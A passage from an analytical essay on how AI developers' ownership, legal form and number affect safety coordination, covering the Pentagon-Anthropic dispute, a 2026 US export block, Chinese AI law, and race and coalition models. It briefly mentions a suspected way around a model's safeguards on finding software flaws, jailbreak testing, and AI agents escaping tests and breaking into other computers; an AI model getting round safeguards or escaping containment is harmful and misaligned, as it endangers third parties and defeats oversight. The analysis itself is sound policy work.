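| xAI | Elon Musk | Control of SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Majority ownership |

A founder who controls his company could in principle be more careful than any ordinary board, because nobody could replace him for giving up revenue. He could also be more reckless, because nobody could restrain him, so founder control should produce more extreme conduct in both directions. One founder's care does not offset another's recklessness, because a careful developer cannot stop a reckless one from publishing a dangerous model for anyone to use.

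The safety records of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, seem to support the pessimistic view. All three rank below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's index. If the order of the six were random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of these three filling the bottom three places.

But the index covers nine companies, and the result weakens when Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are included. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek then rank fourth, seventh and eighth, for a total of 19. Of the 84 ways to place three companies among nine ranks, 16 give a total of 19 or more, so a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

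Even that calculation depends on a debatable definition of founder control. Page and Brin can outvote every other Alphabet shareholder if they vote together, and Anthropic's seven founders can do so on most matters. If control by any group of founders counts, Anthropic and Google join Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and the pattern largely disappears. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* distinguishes Musk's sole control from Anthropic's arrangement, in which a majority of the seven founders decides. That difference is real, but Anthropic's founders have worked together for years and may seldom disagree.

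Money and experience could also explain the ranking. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) asked Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the index, why the leading three did better. Tegmark said they might be good at safety because they were American, or because they were the richest and had been "at this the longest", but declined to guess which. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically from the effect of founder control. The argument about recklessness gives some reason to worry about a developer that one person controls, but the data add only slight support.

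### Nonprofits without a product to sell

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people trust nonprofits to provide things whose quality they can't check, because no owner can keep the money saved by doing a worse job. Safety work is hard for outsiders to check, so by this reasoning a nonprofit should be less tempted to skimp on it. The theory is less useful for predicting what a nonprofit will do with its freedom from profit-seeking owners, which depends on its mission.

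For some of the best-known nonprofit developers, that mission is openness. Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models so that scientists can study how the models came to behave as they do. Volunteers started EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had agreed a year earlier not to release his copy of GPT-2.

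Neither group would gain financially from a risky release, but restricting a model would defeat its purpose. The risk has been small so far because their models are far behind the frontier. They have also done useful safety research. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, several of them at EleutherAI, showed in 2025 that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made a model much harder to retrain for harmful uses. Such work matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't add filters after release.

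Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

The nonprofits LawZero and Ai2 have no shareholders pressing them to release a frontier model, but they can't afford to train one either. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments for the coming year average $191 million a day. LawZero's initial funding of about $30 million would cover less than four hours of that. The $152 million Ai2 won from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 would cover about 19 hours. In 2019, OpenAI faced the same choice between staying free of shareholder pressure and raising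 enough to train frontier models, and it took investors' money.

LawZero may not need a frontier model to be useful, because a system that checks other AI systems could be smaller than they are. But frontier developers would have to adopt that system, so LawZero's success depends on the companies whose incentives it was set up to avoid.

### Governments as developers

A government can pay for computing without promising anyone a return, and it is supposed to protect the whole population. It also wants military and economic power, and it can classify information about its failures. In theory, a government would therefore be careful about harm at home, but less careful where a restriction would help a foreign rival.

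State-backed developers have not yet tested this at the frontier:

- The Technology Innovation Institute, part of Abu Dhabi's government research system, publishes the weights of its Falcon models. Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models in the world when it came out in 2023.
- Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 with its training data and methods documented. They also removed material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it.
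- Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes open-weight models and did what several private Chinese developers had not. In July 2025, with Concordia AI, it published a framework for frontier risks with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should never cross.
- US national laboratories mostly test and use other developers' models. Los Alamos, for example, has run OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers, and the US nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

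The Abu Dhabi, Swiss and Shanghai developers all favour open release. They want prestige, scientific use or independence from American companies, and a hidden model would do little to achieve these goals. None has had to decide whether to hold back a model that would put its country ahead of others.

Weapons programmes are a closer comparison. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military connection only in 1992. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but a state with a secret programme can conceal an accident for years. A democracy with a free press would find that harder, though military secrecy would still hide much of what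 happened.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also influence private developers by buying from them, and military customers tend to want fewer restrictions. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Google abandoned its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025. Krishan reports that Anthropic also once banned military applications and later reversed that policy. All four companies loosened their limits on military use within about two years, despite having different owners and structures.

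Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, kept two limits on the use of Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, during negotiations, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

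The talks failed in February 2026. President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, taking the business Anthropic had lost by refusing to give way. Altman said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

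Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. In the other case, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

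The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as holding that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

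The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying elsewhere. A military needs to know that its tools will work, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how their country fights. But the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract without declaring Anthropic a risk. The declaration threatened Anthropic's sales to every defence contractor and showed other developers what might happen if they refused. It also made a developer's ability to restrict its own model a reason for the state to reject that model.

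Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it is willing to accept a loss, although the contract's full value equals only about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company could lose much more from other business. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or avoid its products.

The limits Anthropic defended were also narrow. Krishan notes that they do not cover AI-assisted targeting when a human makes the final decision. He cites a report linking Anthropic's technology to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even this kind of use would not violate the company's red lines.

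### The June block

Four months after punishing Anthropic for restricting its models too much, the administration acted against the company because it thought Anthropic's restrictions were too weak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens, according to Fortune (2026).

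The order did not require a general shutdown. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

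The government relaxed the controls on 30 June after working with Anthropic on the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reports. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a 19-day block.

The Commerce Department took two commercial models off the market with one letter, and no voluntary agreement has stopped a frontier model so quickly. Anthropic spent weeks deciding how to release Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours to end a single training run after acknowledging an alert. The government's speed is an argument for government control, but safety depends on more than how fast someone can intervene.

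The block was much weaker as a safety measure. Its terms depended on users' nationality, although an American criminal could exploit the same weakness as a foreign one. The government did not publish any test the models had failed or any standard they had to meet to return, so another developer could not have learned from the episode how to avoid a similar order. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in mid-July, but Anthropic had by then had a month to strengthen the safeguards, so that result does not show whether the original concern was justified.

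The same power would have been of little use against Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Commerce could stop Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company that hosts its own models. Commerce has no authority over Zhipu in Beijing and could not have recalled the published weights. The power therefore falls mainly on developers that keep control of their models.

### What Chinese law requires

China requires developers to do several things that many Western companies do voluntarily. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators check the service before launch. An unusually detailed technical standard requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to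 refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, partly with marks hidden in the files.

In the United States, Google developed its watermarking system though no federal law required it, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own refusal tests. A voluntary practice can be better designed than a compulsory one, but a company can abandon it when it becomes burdensome, as several did with their pause pledges. A Chinese company that stopped labeling AI-generated content would break the law. The Future of Life Institute credited much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation.

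However, the Chinese duties mainly address a different danger. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the test questions concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. A model that can write exploits can still pass. China's 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance without penalties.

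The 2023 rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public, and they set no capability limit on weights published for people abroad. Zhipu could therefore comply and still release GLM-5.3 worldwide. China has shown that a state can impose routine safety duties on a competitive industry, but it has not yet used that power to stop a dangerous open-weight release.

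### How much legal form predicts

Legal form is a poor guide to how careful a developer will be. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, but in 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest hacking model from the public for months, while OpenAI missed repeated warnings about its own agents. xAI once had the same status and ranked near the bottom on several measures of safety. Four companies with different control structures all dropped their bans on military work.

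A developer's organizational form is more useful for predicting what it can afford and whether it will publish its models. The nonprofit and state-backed developers described here that release general-purpose models mostly publish the weights, and none is at the frontier. A proposal to restrict open weights would therefore face opposition not only from companies such as Mistral but also from universities and charities, many of which have no profit at stake.

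A developer's organisational form also determines who could end a restriction early. At Meta, Zuckerberg could do so alone. At Anthropic, the founders could do so unless the trust replaced most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation could object but might again face opposition from staff. Any American developer must also consider the US government, which in 2026 penalised one company for refusing to allow a particular use of its technology and then ordered it to withdraw a model.

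## Why would more developers at the frontier make agreement harder?

A developer that ends its restriction early can also make everyone else's less effective. If five companies agree to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands and one publishes it, the other four have given up sales for very little. Each extra developer therefore adds another way for an agreement to fail. How much this matters depends on the kind of danger, how similar the developers are, and how well they can see what the others are doing.

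### When everyone has to comply

Suppose *n* developers make such an agreement and each keeps it with probability *p*. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. If each is 90% likely to keep it, the chance that all do is 81% with two developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten, even though each developer is just as reliable in the larger groups.

An agreement also has to last. If each developer has a 98% chance of complying in any three-month period, two developers have an 85% chance of getting through a year without a breach, while five have a 67% chance.

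Differences between developers lower the odds of full compliance further. Five developers that are each 80% likely to comply will all do so 33% of the time. If four are 95% likely to comply and the fifth only 20% likely, the average is still 80%, but the chance of full compliance falls to 16%. For a given average, the product of the probabilities is largest when they are all equal.

These figures assume that the developers decide independently, which is unrealistic because they see much of the same evidence and one may comply because the others do. Suppose the evidence of danger is clear half the time, and each of five developers has a 95% chance of complying when it is clear and a 65% chance when it isn't. Each developer's average chance of complying is again 80%, but all five now comply 44% of the time. If they always made the same choice, all five would comply 80% of the time, and adding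 a sixth developer who also made that choice would change nothing.

Shared evidence does little when one developer is determined not to comply, because the chance that everyone complies is never higher than the chance that the least reliable developer does. In the example where one developer has a 20% chance of complying, shared evidence could raise the chance that all comply from 16% to 20% at most. One developer's restraint can also make another's breach more likely. If four developers hold a model back, the fifth would be the only supplier, which makes breaching the agreement more profitable. In the worst case, where each of five developers lapses a fifth of the time and no two lapse together, one of them is always in breach.

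Some agreements can work without everyone. If any four of the five are enough, the five developers at 80% succeed 74% of the time. The uneven group succeeds 85% of the time, because its four reliable members rarely need the fifth. Differences between developers can therefore help when the others can go ahead without the least willing one, though they hurt when that developer can spoil the agreement.

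### One mistaken release is enough

More developers can also mean more harmful releases, even when there is no agreement to break and everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member could take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good, and each estimate contains a random error. If the step is harmful, the harm will happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it.

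If each of *n* developers has a probability *q* of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance (*q*) of taking the step, the chance that at least one takes it is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors derive *q* from the size of the errors in each member's estimate of the step's value. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each member has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four members, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

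Nobody in this model is greedy or careless, and the same seems true of the two graduates who published a copy of GPT-2. Bostrom and colleagues give the older example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy.

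The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail because one of them underestimates its value. If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes a harmful release, and the same chance that at least one blocks a useful agreement to prevent it. Both probabilities rise as the number of developers grows.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If every developer relied on the same outside test, they would mostly be right or wrong together, so their number would matter much less. But they would also all share the tester's mistakes. Having many developers also has a benefit that the formula leaves out, since a single overcautious company cannot keep a useful and harmless model from the public.

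Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member of a group should require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of their model, the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in members' estimates are equally large. Someone acting alone should then go ahead if their estimate is above zero, a member of a pair if it is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four if it is above 1. The group could also vote. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

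That remedy depends on the members recognising their situation and being willing to defer to the group. A developer that thinks its rivals are too timid does not want to be bound by their votes. A national law can decide the question for developers in one country, but the most permissive country may still allow what all the others forbid.

### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one developer can undo the others' work depends on the kind of safety they are trying to achieve. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that separate efforts can combine into a public good under different rules.

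| Rule | What determines everyone's safety | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total of all efforts | Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model out of public hands |
| Best shot | The largest effort | Inventing a method that proves a model safe |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, similarly classifies joint safety standards as a summation good, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good, and technical breakthroughs as a best-shot good.

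Some dangers do not fit neatly into one category. When agents escape from tests and break into other people's computers, the damage adds up across developers, so each developer that secures its tests reduces the total even if its rivals do not secure theirs. Models that can write exploits are closer to a weakest-link problem, because defenders' time to prepare ends when the first developer publishes such a model. If a published model gave real help with making a biological weapon, other developers' precautions would hardly matter.

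In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian works out how much effort people make under each rule when they weigh their own costs against their own benefits. Under summation, the person who gains most relative to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. With a weakest link, the person who gains least relative to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from doing more than that person. Adding more people changes neither result if they are all identical. If they differ, it makes the system more reliable under summation and less reliable with a weakest link.

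For example, suppose that an effort of *x* gives a probability of 1 − *e*⁻ˣ of avoiding an accident, and that every developer values avoiding one at 1. Each developer has a different cost per unit of effort, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A developer with a cost of *k* will want a probability of 1 − *k*. On average, the highest of *n* costs is *n*/(*n* + 1) and the lowest is 1/(*n* + 1). With a weakest link, the average chance of avoiding an accident therefore falls from 33% with two developers to 17% with five. Under summation, it rises from 67% to 83%.

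Hirshleifer's findings seem to point the other way. People fall less far short of the ideal effort with a weakest link than under summation, and furthest short with a best shot. In a weakest-link problem, nobody can make up for another person's lapse, so everyone has a reason to do their part. Developers that all take a danger seriously might therefore manage such a problem well. But the result gives little reassurance about a developer that sees no danger, because it has little reason to make the effort even if everyone else depends on it.

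Even people who agree on the goal have to trust each other to pursue it. In an experiment published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose an effort from 1 to 7, with payoffs that depended on the lowest choice in the group. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen 7. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice fell to 1 and stayed there. Fixed pairs playing the same game mostly settled on 7. The players all had the same payoffs, so in this case group size was enough to cause the failure.

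### Punishing a breach

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of ending cooperation can deter them from breaking an agreement. In the standard model of a price-fixing cartel, this threat weakens as the group grows.

Suppose that *n* equal firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of 1 in every round. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is below 1 because firms prefer to have money sooner and because there may not be another round. A firm that keeps the agreement expects to earn

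(1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit of 1 for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, so it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the firms must expect the game to last at least *n* rounds, including the current one. A round lasts as long as it takes to discover a breach. If discovery takes three months, two firms must expect the game to last at least six months, and five must expect at least fifteen. A developer that thinks one breakthrough will settle the contest in a year could therefore keep an agreement with one rival but not with four.

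Unequal shares make the condition harder to meet. A firm that receives a 5% share needs δ to be at least 0.95, or 20 expected rounds, because it has more to gain by taking the whole market. The members can fix this by giving the small firm more than its natural share, but then the larger firms have to accept smaller shares.

The comparison with price-fixing understates the problem in some ways. Customers soon tell a firm when a rival is undercutting it, but a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. Cheating is also harder to reverse. A cartel can take back the market from a firm that cheated, whereas developers cannot recall published weights, and a lead gained by cheating may last. Developers' threats to punish cheating are less credible too, because a price war is good for customers, while racing without restraint again would endanger everyone, including the developers that started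 it as a punishment.

In another way, the comparison is too pessimistic, because a cartel must divide its profit among more firms as it grows, while safety doesn't have to be divided. Suppose each developer also values the safety an agreement brings at 0.2 per round and loses it as soon as anyone cheats. The threshold then falls to 0.3 for two developers and 0.6 for five, and it never goes above 0.8 however many join. A larger group is still harder to hold together, but much less so if its members really value the safety.

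### Racing with more rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

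The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster when it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, so the cost is ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

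or the team chooses full safety if this is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause the disaster. But it gains as much as before by cutting corners.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

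| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In all these cases, five teams are more dangerous than two. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, except when there are two teams and neither knows anybody's capability, because that case has no danger to reduce. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A leader has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, and is more careful if it doesn't know where it stands.

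Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. More information also usually adds danger, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

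The model's result on information concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it need not conflict with the case for transparency. Developers could share evidence about their precautions and say less about how strong their next AI system is. In practice they often do the opposite, because impressive capabilities attract customers and investors.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and give every team the same enmity, the same distribution of skill and the same view of how bad a disaster would be. Their model therefore supports the claim about the number of developers much better than the claim about variety. A worse disaster would not necessarily make developers more careful. Tan (2025) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a loss both rivals would suffer equally cancels out when they decide whether to deploy first.

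### Learning from whoever wins

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start by following them but stop if a rival doesn't follow them. A developer that skips the precautions works *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

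In a fast race, the prize for finishing first is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. They are then better off on average if all of them are safe, provided that

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But safe strategies tend to win out only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(*n* *Hₙ* *v*), where *Hₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers are better off if they are all safe once the risk of disaster is above 33%, however many there are. But safe behavior spreads only if the risk is above 78% with two developers in each race, or above 94% with five. When the risk is between 33% and the higher threshold, developers end up in an unsafe race that leaves them worse off. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that ignores precautions, and that developer wins if it avoids disaster.

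Han and colleagues get a different result for slow races, in which steady income matters more than the final prize. Safe strategies do well there, and developers can take more precautions than is best for them, rather than too few. This problem also grows with the number of developers, because each pays for its own precautions while all share a fixed market. However, the model measures welfare by the developers' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public, so it gives only weak grounds for encouraging real companies to take more risks.

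A later study weakens the claim that variety always makes matters worse. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modeled developers in networks where each competes only with those it is connected to. When all developers had the same number of connections, the results barely changed. When a few had many connections and most had few, unsafe behavior became much less common in both fast and slow races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few developers.

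This counterexample involves a different kind of variety. The simulated developers differ in their connections and influence, but they have the same costs and face the same dangers. They also race in pairs within networks of 100 to about 1,000 members, whereas the handful of developers at the frontier all compete with each other. The study gives some reason to hope that a well-connected company such as Google could spread good habits, but it does not show that anyone would copy those habits if they thought the danger was imaginary.

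### Could one large developer bear the cost?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups have more trouble providing public goods because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit. But he also described "privileged" groups, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone.

Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behavior in models would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $300 million to the industry. Five equal developers would each gain $60 million, so none would pay for it alone. Inequality would solve this problem if one developer received half of the total benefit, because it would gain $150 million and would pay for the method even if the others contributed nothing.

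Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and other countries would benefit. They add that great powers acting separately could still provoke one another to race. Varian's results agree with Olson's when the outcome depends on the members' total effort (summation) or on the largest single effort (best shot). In both cases, one member may end up doing all the work.

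Olson's argument works for goods that one member can supply, such as research, testing tools and repairs to shared software. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview came close to supplying such a good, because Anthropic bore much of the cost while everyone who used the repaired software benefited. But one developer cannot supply another's restraint. Anthropic could hold back Mythos indefinitely without preventing Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. A rich company or government could pay a rival to hold back, but the price would rise with the number of rivals that could demand payment.

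### Other industries have many firms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists the number of relevant actors among the main risk factors. His comparison of AI with other industries is open to the objection that flying is very safe even though hundreds of airlines compete on price.

Unlike an airline that neglects maintenance, a developer that publishes a dangerous model puts its rivals' customers at risk, along with people who use no AI at all. The airline's own planes crash and its passengers go elsewhere, but other airlines' planes fly as safely as before.

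Another difference is that a regulator can ground a plane or an entire airline, which changes the problem far more than having fewer airlines would. Varian finds that in a weakest-link problem, making whoever causes an accident pay for the damage is generally not enough. It works better if a court sets a standard of care and holds liable only those who fall below it. With a standard, everyone also knows what level of effort to expect from the others, so they are less likely to settle for a low one. Frontier developers in different countries have no common authority that could set such a standard.

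Safe industries also had time to learn from their accidents. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,000 people before Congress introduced effective inspections in 1852. AI developers could learn from accidents on that scale too, but not from one that people cannot recover from. The comparison therefore shows that many competitors can be safe under a common, enforceable standard, but it offers much less evidence about whether they would agree to one voluntarily.

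### Is the problem easier than it looks?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that agreement is as hard as people suppose. She notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead four of the main developers, all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether a joint pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided on one. She accepts that China's leader would have to be involved, but sees no clear reason why nobody could persuade him or offer him something he wants.

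This is a good reply to anyone who treats the formulas as forecasts. Those five people can talk, bargain and make their promises conditional on each other's, so their choices need not be independent. If their choices were independent and each person had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Grace is also right that four wealthy and capable people have more options than the players in a simple game.

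But her argument depends on there being few decision-makers, so it supports the idea that numbers matter, even though she disputes how large the relevant number is. The best count is of decision-makers who can independently break an agreement, and there may be fewer of them than there are companies. A government that can bind every developer in its country turns many decisions into one. If the United States and China each fully controlled their developers, and no other country had capable ones, *n* would be two.

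Neither government currently has that degree of control. American developers can still publish weights, Chinese law did not stop the release of GLM-5.3, and Mistral is outside both countries. The four leading developers on Grace's list could probably slow much of the frontier, but a weakest-link agreement would also need developers not on the list, including some committed to publishing their weights.

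### The danger of having too few

If having more developers is dangerous, one remedy is to have fewer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success, which would also have left fewer developers competing.

A single developer would have no rival to race against, but it would also have nobody to expose its mistakes, offer customers an alternative or resist it if its leaders tried to seize political power. Merging all the developers into one would make everything depend on one group's judgment. The unilateralist's curse is the risk that the most optimistic of many developers will act when the others would not. A sole developer may also be too optimistic, and nobody else's caution would then affect what it does.

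To compare the two dangers with invented numbers, suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of releasing something catastrophic and a 10% chance of being willing to abuse its power. If abuse succeeds only when every developer is willing, its probability with n developers is 0.1ⁿ. The sum of the two probabilities is 15% for one developer, about 11% for two, 14% for three and 23% for five. Two is the safest number in this example, because adding a second developer lowers the risk of abuse from 10% to 1% but raises the risk of a catastrophic release only from 5% to about 10%.

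Other numbers would give a different answer. If each developer had only a 1% chance of a harmful release, having two developers would be about as safe as having three, with a total risk of around 3% in either case. The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently whether to abuse their power, but two companies with the same owners or the same government might do so together. Still, it shows that going from five developers to two affects the risk differently from going from two to one.

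Developers could reduce the number of independent decisions without merging if they accepted a common rule on which models none of them may release, while still competing on price and quality. Customers would still have a choice, and staff with doubts about one company could work for another. But someone would have to enforce the rule, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every developer would hold a great deal of power. Critics of concentration would want to know who appoints the enforcer, who can overrule it and whether it could favor one company. Developers that already distrust one another would want to know the same before agreeing to join.

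## If the leading developers slow down, what do the followers do?

An agreement to slow down has to include every developer that could take the lead while the others hold back. How many there are depends on how far behind a developer can be and still catch up in time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, can be used to estimate how far behind each developer is. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind.

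The table applies that rate to the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 for each developer's best released model.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.16 | 7.9 |
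| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 8.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.43 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 11.0 |

Counting OpenAI, three developers were within three months of the lead, four within six months and at least nine within a year. The scores for xAI and DeepSeek come from models released in 2025, so both companies were probably closer to the lead than they look here. A three-month pause would mainly need three American companies to agree, while a year-long one would also need Chinese companies.

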